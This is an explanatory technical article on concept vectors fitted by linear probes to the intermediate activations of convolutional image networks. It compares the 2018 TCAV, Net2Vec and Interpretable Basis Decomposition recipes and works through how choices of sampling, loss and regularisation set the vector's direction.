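# Concept vectors from linear classifiers on the intermediate activations of convolutional networks

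## What a concept vector is and where the idea came from

A concept vector is a direction in the activation space of an image-recognition network that represents a property people can name, such as "striped", "wooden" or "dog". To find one, researchers collect images with and without the property, record the activations (output values) of one layer for each image, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights are the concept vector, which some papers call a concept embedding or a concept activation vector (CAV). The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned, and took its present form in three papers from 2018.

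Researchers developed concept vectors because training fixes the meaning of a network's output but of very little that the network computes before it. A network trained on labelled photographs outputs a list of class probabilities that anyone can read, but the thousands of numbers it computes along the way have no labels.

### What a convolutional layer outputs

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer has a set of feature detectors, called channels, and each channel runs the same small computation at every position in the image. The result is a grid of numbers, called the channel's activation map, with high values where the channel's pattern occurs and low or zero values elsewhere. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the stacked maps of all channels in a layer as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the channel.

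The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network used in much of the early work, has 256 channels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists layer sizes for ResNet-50, a deeper network. These go from a 28 × 28 grid with 256 channels in the early blocks to a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels at the end, so the deeper layers have more detectors but represent position more coarsely.

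Another way to divide the block is to take the values of every channel at one position. At the end of ResNet-50, this gives 49 lists of 2,048 numbers, one for each cell of the grid. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) treats each list as a separate activation vector for one patch of the image.

### Points and directions

Two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, and three give its position in a room. Similarly, 256 numbers give the position of a point in a 256-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Nobody can picture this space, but the same geometry applies. Each channel is one axis, and patches with similar channel values lie close together.

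A direction in this space assigns a weight to each channel. In a toy layer with two channels, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to green, a plausible direction for the concept "striped fabric" is w = (0.8, −0.6). The weight on green is negative because striped green things tend to be plants. The dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, measures how far a patch lies along this direction. A patch with activations (3, 1) gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, and a patch with activations (1, 3) gets −1.0.

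A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Studying channels one at a time therefore covers only 256 of the infinitely many directions in the space. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares the channels to the alphabet. The 26 letters are a basis for English, but the common combinations of letters reveal far more about what the language can express.

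### Linear probes on a frozen network

A linear probe turns a direction into a yes-or-no test. For an activation vector a it computes

score = w·a + b

where w holds one weight per entry of a, and b is a single number that sets the cut-off. A score above zero counts as "concept present" and a score below zero as "concept absent". With b = −1 the first toy patch scores 0.8 and passes, while the other scores −2 and fails. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line in the toy layer and a flat surface of 255 dimensions (a hyperplane) in a space of 256. The vector w stands at right angles to this surface and points to the "yes" side, so it is the direction in which the score climbs fastest. Changing b slides the surface without turning it, which is why only w serves as the concept vector.

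Training the probe adjusts only w and b, and the network stays frozen. If the network could change too, training would rearrange its activations to make the concept easier to separate, and the vector would then describe an altered network instead of the one under study. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. They implement this by blocking the probe's error signal from flowing back into the network.

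Alain and Bengio's main experiment put a probe on each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, with the network's own ImageNet classes as labels. The error on held-out images was 99% for a probe on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell throughout except for one tiny increase. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, but a linear probe measures how accessible the information is, and that can improve while the total amount shrinks. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person who needs to escape the lion can't use it.

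In their small test on handwritten digits, the random features of an untrained network were enough to cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore does not establish that the network learned what the probe detects. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute concept vectors, uses a looser standard. It treats a network as having learned a concept by a given layer if a classifier can separate the concept's images from random ones there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), by Shi, Li and colleagues, uses a stricter standard that seems safer. It places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence and reserves the top for work that changes a feature and measures the effect on the network's behaviour.

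### Broden and the search for single channels

Probes need labelled images, and much of this work uses those in Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing collections for *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged synonyms so that each concept corresponds to one English word, and kept only labels with at least ten images. Broden contains over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words name both an object and a part.

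Broden has two kinds of labels. A pixel-level label is a mask that marks where the concept is, and masks can overlap, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". A whole-image label records only that the concept applies to the image. Masks can be converted to whole-image labels, but not the other way around, and scenes and textures have no masks. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) counts 1,189 concepts with whole-image labels, 682 of which also have masks, after dropping eight scenes for lack of validation images. The number of images per concept varies widely, averaging 38 for scenes and 59,250 for colours. The dataset is still in use, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes 148 object concepts from it to fit linear probes on a ResNet-50.

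Bau and colleagues built Broden to test, without probes, whether individual channels already act as detectors for nameable things. For each channel, they found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, enlarged the activation map to image size, and marked everything above the threshold. They then compared the marked region with each concept's mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. They counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it does not change the ranking of networks.

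They also tested an earlier claim that single channels are no more meaningful than random mixtures of channels. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places and randomly rotated its 256-dimensional activation space, so that each new axis mixed all the old channels. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original channels were much more meaningful than random mixtures.

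This result conflicts less with the idea of concept vectors than it may seem to. The rotation preserves all the information available to a linear probe. If Q is the rotation, w the probe's weights and a the activations, then (Qw)·(Qa) = w·a, so a probe with rotated weights gives the same scores as before. The test compares channels with random directions, so it doesn't show whether a direction fitted to a concept does better than the best single channel. Bau and colleagues themselves expected that a concept would often align with several channels together.

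### Why channels run out

Fong and Vedaldi turned that expectation into a counting argument. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels and Broden lists 1,197 concepts, so if each concept needed its own channel, at least 941 would have none. The shortage is worse in the first layer, where Fong and Vedaldi count 10.7 concepts per channel for the concepts with masks and 18.6 for the full set. If several concepts shared a channel, its activation alone would not show which one was present, and other channels would be needed to distinguish them. The layer must therefore represent some concepts through combinations of channels, or not represent them at all.

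That last alternative is the weakest part of the argument. A network trained to distinguish ImageNet's classes may not need to represent "headboard", and a long list of labels does not show that the network encodes them all. Fong and Vedaldi conclude only that a network may need more concepts than it has channels, in which case its representation is at least partly distributed. The idea of distributed representation is much older, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986.

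The argument is still part of current theory, which adds that features can interfere with one another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states it as a pigeonhole principle, in which some neurons must respond to several features if there are more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues use the word superposition only for a stronger condition, in which features outnumber dimensions and their directions overlap. A space of 256 dimensions can contain at most 256 directions at right angles to one another. Any further direction overlaps with some of the others, so a reading along it picks up part of their signal whenever those features are present. This interference is tolerable as long as few features occur at once.

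A channel can respond to two concepts without superposition. In the toy layer, if one concept lies along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71), each channel contributes to both concepts, but the two directions are perpendicular and so do not interfere. Reading either concept requires the right combination of channels, which a linear probe is used to find.

### Three methods of 2018

Fong and Vedaldi asked to what extent a single channel encodes a concept fully and exclusively, and how many channels are needed when one is not enough. For each concept in the Broden dataset, their method, Net2Vec, learns a weight for every channel of a layer, either to detect the concept in an image or to segment it. The weights form an embedding of the concept that can be compared with the embeddings of other concepts.

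Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a 2017 preprint with a conference version in 2018. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept matters to a prediction, such as how much stripes matter to "zebra". The user supplies example images of the concept, and a linear classifier separates their activations from those of random images. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

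Bolei Zhou and David Bau, both from the Network Dissection team, and two colleagues wanted to know which nameable concepts make up the evidence for a particular prediction, such as "living room". In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2018), they trained a classifier for each of 660 object and part concepts from Broden and rewrote the network's weights for a class as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder.

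The 2018 methods fit a linear classifier to the activations of a frozen network and use the classifier's weights as the concept's vector. Alain and Bengio had trained such classifiers in 2016, but they used the error rate to assess each layer. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio among the work that supports their approach, and Zhou and colleagues describe CAVs as concurrent work with a role similar to that of their own vectors.

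The classifiers differ in which slice of the activation block they take as input and in how they penalise mistakes. Fong and Vedaldi use logistic classifiers, as do Zhou and colleagues, while the original TCAV code defaults to a linear support vector machine, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out. *α-TCAV* (2026) keeps the same definition, deriving its vectors from a linear classifier on one layer's activations, but it treats each vector as a random quantity because a new sample of example images gives a somewhat different direction.

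## From a labelled image to training examples

A linear probe is trained on lists of numbers, each with a yes-or-no label. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of values for each channel, and a concept's label may apply to the entire image or to a few pixels. Researchers must therefore decide how to turn the block of activations into lists, and which lists to use as positives (examples with the concept) and negatives (examples without it). The 2018 papers differ in these choices, so two vectors named "dog" can come from very different training data.

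### Flattening, averaging and splitting

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a 2 × 2 grid of values. For some image, channel 1 is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and channel 2 is 1 everywhere.

Flattening puts all the values in one list, (4, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Kim and colleagues use this input. They define their vectors for any layer with m neurons, and for a convolutional layer m is width × height × channels. The probe then has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the concept vector for the toy layer has 8 entries.

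Averaging replaces each activation map with its mean, which gives (1, 1). Fong and Vedaldi do this in the classification version of Net2Vec, where the task is to tell whether a concept occurs anywhere in the image.

Splitting the grid makes each position a separate example. The image yields four short lists, one (4, 1) and three (0, 1), and the concept's mask provides a label for each. Fong and Vedaldi split the grid in the segmentation version of Net2Vec, and Zhou and colleagues do so for all their concepts.

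Flattening loses no information, since anyone could rebuild the block from the list. But the same pattern in another place becomes a different input. If the 4 moves to the bottom right, the list changes to (0, 0, 0, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1), and a probe that relies on the first entry no longer detects it.

Averaging gives (1, 1) regardless of where the 4 is. It also gives (1, 1) for an image in which channel 1 is 1 everywhere, so a strong response in one spot can have the same average as a weak response everywhere. This affects small objects most. On a 14 × 14 grid, an activation of 10 in a single cell adds only 0.05 to the channel's average.

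Splitting preserves the strength of each local response but discards the spatial arrangement. The probe gets (4, 1) without the position of its cell or the contents of neighbouring cells. This loses less information than it seems to, because the values in one cell of a deep layer already depend on a wide patch of the image.

Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of the averaged input equals the average of the scores at the separate positions, whatever the weights. With weights w = (1, −0.5), for example, the four positions score 3.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0.5, and the averaged input (1, 1) also scores 0.5. A vector fitted to averaged activations can therefore also score single positions, although it was not tested on them during training.

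Averaging is also a special case of flattening, because a flattened probe gives exactly the averaged score when its weights for each channel are the same at all positions. A flattened probe can therefore represent every solution that an averaged probe can, and many others.

### What the extra weights cost

The last convolutional layer of the network VGG16 has a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels, which gives 100,352 activations per image. A probe trained on the flattened activations needs a weight for each one, while a probe trained on the average over the grid, or on individual grid cells, needs only 512. Treating each cell as a separate example also turns one image into 196 examples, but neighbouring cells are so similar that these provide much less information than 196 independent examples would.

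Kim and colleagues use small example sets, in some experiments only 30 images from a search engine. If a user adds 30 random images as negatives, a flat surface can almost always separate the resulting 60 points in a space of 100,352 dimensions, however they are labelled. The 512 dimensions of the averaged input are also enough. A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the concept, and the many surfaces that achieve it can face quite different directions.

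Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector. As a safeguard, they fit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time, and keep only concepts that give consistent results. This catches a vector that depends on chance features of one batch of negatives. It is less effective against chance features of the positives if every run uses the same 30 images.

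Where the concept happens to appear in the example images can affect the concept vector. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls a concept vector spatially dependent if it is more similar to the activations of images with the concept in one place than to those of images with it in another. This requires that the layer's activations depend on the concept's location and that the example images tend to show the concept in the same place. The paper tests the null hypothesis that concept vectors cannot be spatially dependent by varying the concept's location in the example images, and rejects it.

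In the toy layer, if every positive example has its 4 at the top left, the flattened probe can put all its weight on that one entry. The vector is then labelled "striped" but represents "striped at the top left". Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so ordinary collections of dog pictures could easily cause a milder version of this problem. A vector fitted to averages is much less prone to it because it has no separate entry for each position, though a channel that responds mostly near the edges could still carry some information about position.

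### On-off channels in Net2Vec

The segmentation version of Net2Vec covers the 682 Broden concepts that have masks. Before passing the activations to the probe, Fong and Vedaldi set each one to 1 if it exceeds its channel's cut-off and to 0 otherwise. They use the same cut-off as Bau and colleagues, which only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.

If the cut-offs in the toy layer were 3 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2, one position would become (1, 0) and the other three (0, 0). Channel 2 would be 0 everywhere, and an activation of 40 in channel 1 would become 1, just as the 4 does.

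The activations that pass the cut-off are very sparse. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has a 13 × 13 grid and 256 channels. At a rate of 0.5%, an average cell has 1.3 channels switched on, and an average channel is on in fewer than one of the 169 cells of an image. A single channel therefore gives no response to many images, and a combination of channels is more likely to respond. When Fong and Vedaldi segmented concepts with the best single channel, the overlap with the mask was zero for many images that contained the concept, often because no activation had passed the cut-off.

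The on-off step turns every channel on at the same low rate, so a channel with large raw values doesn't dominate the sum. It also gives the combined probe the same kind of input as the single channels, which makes the comparison between them fairer. However, the probe cannot use moderate responses, even if many channels show one at the same place.

Unlike the general probe, the segmentation probe has no cut-off term b, so a position where no channel is on has a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Fong and Vedaldi include only positions above one half in the predicted mask. A position is therefore included only if the positive weights of its active channels outweigh the negative ones.

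The classification version skips the on-off step and averages the activations directly. It covers all 1,189 concepts, including the scenes and textures without masks. The network has already set negative activations to zero, so averaging never cancels a positive response in one place against a negative one in another.

### Matching masks to the grid

A mask is much finer than an activation map, so researchers who split the grid must resize one of them. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge the activations. Their code (uithub hosts a copy) applies bilinear interpolation to the on-off maps, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. For AlexNet, the mask is 113 × 113 pixels, so each image provides 12,769 labelled points, all interpolated from the same 169 cells.

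Zhou and colleagues shrink the masks instead, using nearest-neighbour sampling, which gives each grid cell the label of a single mask pixel. If a mask of 112 × 112 pixels shrinks to a 7 × 7 grid, each cell's label comes from one pixel in a block of 256. An object 8 pixels square then has a one in four chance of producing a positive cell. Otherwise, all the cells it touches count as negatives.

Enlarging the activations keeps small objects in the labels, but it can't add detail that the layer never had. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* that most of the concepts for which the combined segmentation probe did worse than a single channel were small, averaging around 1% of the image. An object that size covers less than two cells' worth of area on a 13 × 13 grid.

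Zhou and colleagues use the raw activations without converting them to on-off values. They removed concepts with fewer than 10 images, which left 660, and use about 30,000 images for training and testing combined. Masks in Broden can overlap, so one cell is often positive for several concepts. They therefore train each probe independently, so that a cell can be classified as both "cat" and "leg".

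### How many positives and negatives

Most concepts are rare. The average scene category in Broden has 38 images, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

For classification, Fong and Vedaldi correct for this by drawing positives and negatives with equal probability during training. For the average scene, each positive is then drawn more than 1,500 times as often as each negative. Nearly every image contains colours, so for them each negative is drawn more often than each positive. Fong and Vedaldi also measure accuracy on a balanced validation set, where always answering "no" scores only 50%.

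Repeating images adds no information about the concept. The classification probe did worse than the best single channel for 133 concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to overfitting, meaning the weights fit accidental features of the few examples.

In principle, the ratio of positives to negatives should have little effect on the direction. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an example a is positive are

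log [P(yes | a) / P(no | a)] = log [p(a | yes) / p(a | no)] + log [P(yes) / P(no)]

Here p(a | yes) is the distribution of activations for positives, and p(a | no) is the distribution for negatives. Drawing positives more often changes only the last term, which is the same for every example. If the log-odds are a linear function of the activations, this changes only the cut-off b, not the concept vector w. For example, going from a ratio of 1:1 to 1:20 lowers b by log 20, or about 3. Real activations fit this assumption only roughly, so the direction of w may still shift somewhat.

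In the segmentation version, nearly all the pixels of an image may lie outside a small object. Fong and Vedaldi don't resample the pixels to correct this imbalance, but give those inside and outside the object different weights in the training loss.

### Hard negative mining

Zhou and colleagues use 20 negatives for each positive and choose some of the negatives deliberately. A 7 × 7 grid divides 30,000 images into almost 1.5 million cells. A concept with 500 positive cells would use 10,000 negatives, less than 1% of the total. If these were drawn at random, most would show walls, sky or floor, which a probe can reject without learning much about the concept.

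Hard negative mining selects the more difficult negative examples. Researchers usually train the probe on a random sample of negatives, run it on the rest, add the ones it wrongly scores highest to the training set, and train again. Zhou and colleagues do this for five rounds.

Mining can change the direction of the concept vector. Suppose the concept is "striped fabric", channel 1 responds to stripes and channel 2 responds to the texture of cloth. The positives are at (4, 1) and the first negatives, plain curtains, are at (0, 1). Only channel 1 differs, so the probe can separate them with w = (1, 0) and b = −2. A zebra crossing at (4, 0) then scores 2, the same as striped fabric, so mining adds it to the negatives. The zebra crossing differs from the fabric only in channel 2, so the probe now needs a positive weight on that channel too. With w = (1, 4) and b = −6, the fabric scores 2 and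 both negatives score −2.

The Bayes argument does not apply here, because mining selects negatives by their activations, which changes p(a | no) and therefore the vector's direction. This is the purpose of the method, but it also makes the vector depend on the quality of the labels. A dog that an annotator missed counts as a negative and would get one of the highest scores among them, so mining is likely to select it and train the probe to reject it.

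Zhou and colleagues describe the sampling in two slightly inconsistent ways. They write in the overview that they balance images with the concept present or absent at the centre, but in the experimental section they describe a probe for every grid position and the 1:20 ratio. The experimental section is more detailed and is probably the better guide to what they ran.

### How the negatives shape the vector

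A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the negatives define the concept as much as the positives do. In the simplest linear classifier, for example, the vector is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation. The 2018 probes use more elaborate rules, but their vectors also depend on how the positives differ from the negatives.

The two versions of Net2Vec use different negative examples for "dog". For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi train only on images that contain a dog. The positives are the pixels on the dog, and the negatives are the other pixels in those images, such as the carpet, the grass or the person holding the lead. Because the surroundings are negatives, responding to them doesn't help the probe. But the probe isn't trained to reject cats unless a cat appears in the same image as a dog.

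Their IoU score has the same gap, because they also compute it only on images that contain the concept. It measures how well the probe outlines a dog in an image known to contain one, so false positives in images without dogs do not lower it.

For classification, the positives are all images with a dog and the negatives are all images without one. Images of cats now count as negatives, but so do images of offices, mountains and swimming pools. A probe can separate many of these from dog pictures by the scene alone, so detecting lawns or sofas may help it as much as detecting fur. Broden also adds some noise because its five source collections label different kinds of things. An image that shows stripes may lack the label "striped" and be used as a negative.

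The fitted vectors partly support this. Fong and Vedaldi found that the classification vectors are more sensitive to context than the segmentation vectors. When they plotted the vectors for 20 common objects, the classification vectors for sheep, cow and horse formed a group apart from those for cat and dog. They attributed this split to outdoor and indoor surroundings. The segmentation vectors for all the animals were grouped together. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the negatives, because the two versions also differ in averaging and in the on-off step.

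Kim and colleagues let the user collect positive examples of any concept, including one the network was never trained to recognize. This makes the method easy to use, but the vector can encode anything the positives share and the random negatives lack. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the pictures of executives also showed suits.

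### Relative vectors

Users who want a vector for a specific distinction, such as brown hair versus black hair, can train the classifier with images of one concept as positives and images of the other as negatives. Kim and colleagues call the resulting vector a relative concept activation vector. With random negatives, the vectors for two such concepts point in similar directions, because both include everything that distinguishes pictures of hair from random photographs.

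Suppose channel 1 responds mainly to stripes and channel 2 to any regular pattern. The average activations are (3, 3) for striped images, (1, 3) for dotted images and (0, 0) for random photographs. Subtracting the random average from the striped average gives (3, 3), which puts half of the weight on patterns in general. Subtracting the dotted average instead gives (2, 0), because the response that stripes and dots share cancels out.

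The method extends to more than two concepts. For "dotted", "striped" and "meshed", Kim and colleagues suggest combining the other two sets to serve as the negatives for each concept. They use relative vectors in many experiments, including those on stripes in zebra pictures and on the signs doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

A relative vector measures whether an image is closer to stripes or to dots, not whether it has a pattern at all, so an image with neither still gets a score. In the toy layer, the vector (2, 0) gives a dotted image 2 and a random photograph 0, and the zero means only that channel 1 did not respond. Two papers that report a vector for "striped" may therefore disagree only because one used random photographs as negatives and the other used dots.

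The table sets out the five recipes, with the number of inputs for a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels.

| Recipe | Input to the probe | Positives | Negatives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, standard | All activations, flattened (100,352) | The user's example images, as few as 30 | Random images | New random images for each run, typically 500 runs |
| Kim and colleagues, relative | All activations, flattened (100,352) | Images of one concept | Images of one or more other concepts | Depends on the sets chosen |
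| Fong and Vedaldi, classification | Average of each channel (512) | Images with the concept, for 1,189 concepts | All other images | Equal chance of drawing either kind |
| Fong and Vedaldi, segmentation | On-off value of each channel at one position (512) | Pixels inside the mask, for 682 concepts | Pixels outside the mask in the same images | Penalty weighted by the concept's average size |
| Zhou and colleagues | Raw value of each channel in one grid cell (512) | Cells with the concept after shrinking the mask, for 660 objects and parts | Cells without the concept | 1:20, with five rounds of hard negative mining |

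## How the log-loss turns labels into a direction

If one vector separates the examples labelled positive from those labelled negative, vectors that point in slightly different directions usually do too. Which one becomes the concept vector depends on the loss, which measures how far the probe's answers are from the labels, and on the procedure that minimises it. The logistic classifiers of Fong and Vedaldi and of Zhou and colleagues minimise the log-loss, also called binary cross-entropy, while the support vector machine in Kim and colleagues' code minimises the hinge loss.

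### The log-loss and its gradient

A logistic probe converts its score s = w·a + b to a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5 that the concept is present, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The log-loss of an example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its correct label, which is −log p for "yes" and −log(1 − p) for "no". For a positive example, the loss is 0.13 at a score of 2, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at −2. As the score falls further, the loss rises by almost the same amount, reaching 5.01 at −5.

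Gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Let y be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is then p − y. For a positive example, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−s)), and its derivative is −e^(−s) / (1 + e^(−s)), which is p − 1. Since each weight multiplies one entry of a, the gradients are

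gradient for w = average of (p − y) a

gradient for b = average of (p − y)

Each step subtracts a multiple of these gradients, so it adds a multiple of each positive example's activations to w and subtracts a multiple of each negative example's. Each multiple is proportional to the error in the example's predicted probability. A positive example with p = 0.1 has 90 times the influence of one with p = 0.99.

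If training starts with w and b at zero, every probability is 0.5 and every error has the same size. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first step then points along the average positive minus the average negative, so a logistic probe starts out as a mean-difference classifier. At the 1:20 ratio that Zhou and colleagues use, the first step would instead point along the average positive minus 20 times the average negative, and b would have to adjust before the two averages counted equally.

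### A worked example with four points

Suppose a layer has two channels, and each channel's overall average has been subtracted, so values can be negative. The positives are (0.5, −1) and (1.5, 1), and the negatives are (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). The average positive is (1, 0) and the average negative is (−1, 0), so the first step points along (1, 0). Channel 2 gets no weight in this step because its average is 0 in both classes.

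If the first step sets w to (1, 0), the scores are 0.5 and 1.5 for the positives and −0.5 and −1.5 for the negatives. All four are on the correct side, but training continues because the loss is not zero. The positive at (0.5, −1) has a probability of 0.62 and an error of 0.38, while the one at (1.5, 1) has a probability of 0.82 and an error of 0.18. The next step from the positives is proportional to

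0.38 × (0.5, −1) + 0.18 × (1.5, 1) = (0.46, −0.20)

The negatives mirror the positives and contribute the same amount. The weight on channel 2 therefore becomes negative.

As the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary have by far the largest errors, so w turns to move the boundary away from them. Its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the distance from the boundary to the nearest example as large as possible. Here, that direction gives both positives the same score. Solving 0.5w₁ − w₂ = 1 and 1.5w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives w = (1, −0.5), or (0.894, −0.447) after rescaling to length 1. All four points are then 0.894 from the boundary, whereas the nearest points were 0.5 away when w pointed along (1, 0). The two directions are 26.6 degrees apart.

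The turn slows drastically because the errors that drive it shrink as the scores grow. With a step size of 1, w has turned about 24 degrees after 1,000 steps, but it needs several hundred million steps to come within one degree of the limit. Real training stops long before that, with w pointing somewhere between the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction.

Channel 2 gets a substantial weight even though its average is the same with and without the concept. The weight is useful because the two channels vary together within each class. The positive example with the weaker response in channel 1 also has the lower value in channel 2, so subtracting channel 2 brings the positive examples' scores closer together. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that the concept changes that channel, which is one reason some researchers prefer the mean difference.

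### Data that a flat surface can separate

Once w separates the training examples, making it longer always lowers the loss. In the four-point example, w = (1, −0.5) gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of −1, for an average loss of 0.31. Doubling w lowers the loss to 0.13, and multiplying it by ten lowers it to 0.00005. Because the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, no finite vector minimises the loss, and the length of w mostly reflects when training stopped.

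A probe with more weights than examples can almost always separate the classes, because requiring a particular score on each of n examples gives n linear equations. With at least n weights, these equations have a solution unless the activations are linearly dependent.

*Probing the Probes* reports this on real data. It trained an unregularised logistic probe for each of 148 object concepts, using 50 positive and 50 negative images and a late layer of ResNet-50 with far more than 100 activations. All 148 probes classified every training image correctly. Their average accuracy on held-out images was 81%, and a further test with probes trained on false positives suggests that much of this accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. Because the length of each vector had no clear meaning, the paper kept only its direction, v/‖v‖.

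The direction is not fully determined either. The log-loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, but when no finite w minimises the loss, different optimisers can move w in different directions. *Probing the Probes* cites a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that, for separable data and a probe without the cut-off term b, gradient descent on the log-loss turns w towards the maximum-margin direction, as in the four-point example. It also reports that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, gave vectors with a markedly different distribution of weights.

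The gradient formula helps explain the difference. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training activations, so if w starts at zero, gradient descent keeps it a weighted sum of those activations. With 100 training images, w stays in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, even in a layer with 100,000. Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient is (−0.9, −0.01), gradient descent moves almost entirely along channel 1, while Adam moves both weights by about the same amount. This rescaling generally takes w out of the subspace spanned by the training activations.

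The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the vectors in *Probing the Probes*, because the paper fitted them with scikit-learn, a Python library whose logistic regression uses a different optimiser by default and includes b.

### Regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. The most common kind, L2, minimises

average log-loss + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lengthening w now has a cost, so a finite minimum exists even for separable data. At that minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

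w = (1/λ) × average of (y − p) a

A large λ keeps w short. If the classes are balanced, all scores then stay close to zero, all probabilities stay close to 0.5, and w is approximately the mean difference divided by 4λ. If the classes are unbalanced but b is not penalised, the probabilities settle near the proportion of positives instead, and w still points along the mean difference. A small λ lets w grow and turn towards the maximum-margin direction. Varying λ therefore traces much the same path that gradient descent follows over time, and stopping early has a similar effect to a strong penalty.

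L1 regularisation instead penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. *Probing the Probes* describes both penalties as prior assumptions about the concept vector. L2 corresponds to a normal distribution for each weight, and L1 to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. A prior can help when examples are scarce, but nobody knows how the weights of a true concept direction are distributed. The paper's own vectors had roughly normal weights when trained on activations from before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When trained on activations from after the ReLU, their weights closely followed a Laplace distribution. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence for either prior, because the fitted vectors may not be the true directions, and it doesn't use regularisation.

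Logistic regression in scikit-learn applies an L2 penalty by default, so most users get one whether or not they intend to. The default setting C = 1 multiplies the sum of the losses instead of the penalty. This corresponds to λ = 1/n in the formula above for n examples, so the penalty weakens as the dataset grows. It also weakens as the activations get larger. If a layer's values are ten times larger, the same predictions need weights a tenth as large, and the effective penalty is 100 times weaker. Two layers probed with the same default settings can therefore give concept vectors at quite different points between the mean difference and the maximum margin.

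### Hinge loss in the TCAV code

The hinge loss is 1 − s for a positive example with a score s below 1, and 1 + s for a negative example with a score above −1. Otherwise it is zero. Every example with a nonzero hinge loss has equal weight in the gradient for w, and the rest have no influence. With the log-loss, an example's influence shrinks gradually as its score moves further to the correct side, but never reaches zero. For example, a positive with a score of 2 has a log-loss of 0.13 but a hinge loss of zero.

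When training starts from zero weights with balanced classes, all examples lie inside the band, so the first step with the hinge loss points along the mean difference, as it does with the log-loss. With a weak L2 penalty and separable data, the support vector machine also finds the same maximum-margin direction as the log-loss, but with a finite vector. In the four-point example, that vector is exactly (1, −0.5).

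The table gives the angle between the fitted vector and the mean difference in that example, with the same L2 penalty added to the average of each loss.

| Penalty λ | Log-loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7° | 0° |
| 1 | 5.5° | 11.3° |
| 0.1 | 16.4° | 26.6° |
| 0.01 | 21.4° | 26.6° |
| Limit as λ approaches 0 | 26.6° | 26.6° |

Changing the penalty can move the vector more than changing the loss does. But at an intermediate penalty, the two losses can still produce different vectors, which in this example are 10 degrees apart at λ = 0.1. A paper that specifies only "a linear classifier" therefore doesn't fully define its vector, which also depends on the software's default loss and penalty.

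### The weighted loss in Net2Vec

For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi compute a loss for every pixel and weight it by the size of the concept. Written as a log-loss, it is

−[α y log p + (1 − α)(1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where 1 − α is the average fraction of the image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 1% of the image on average, α is 0.99, and each pixel inside the object counts 99 times as much as a pixel outside it. There are also 99 times as many pixels outside, so the two groups have equal total weight. From zero weights, the first step again points along a mean difference, this time between the average on-off pattern inside the object and the average pattern outside it.

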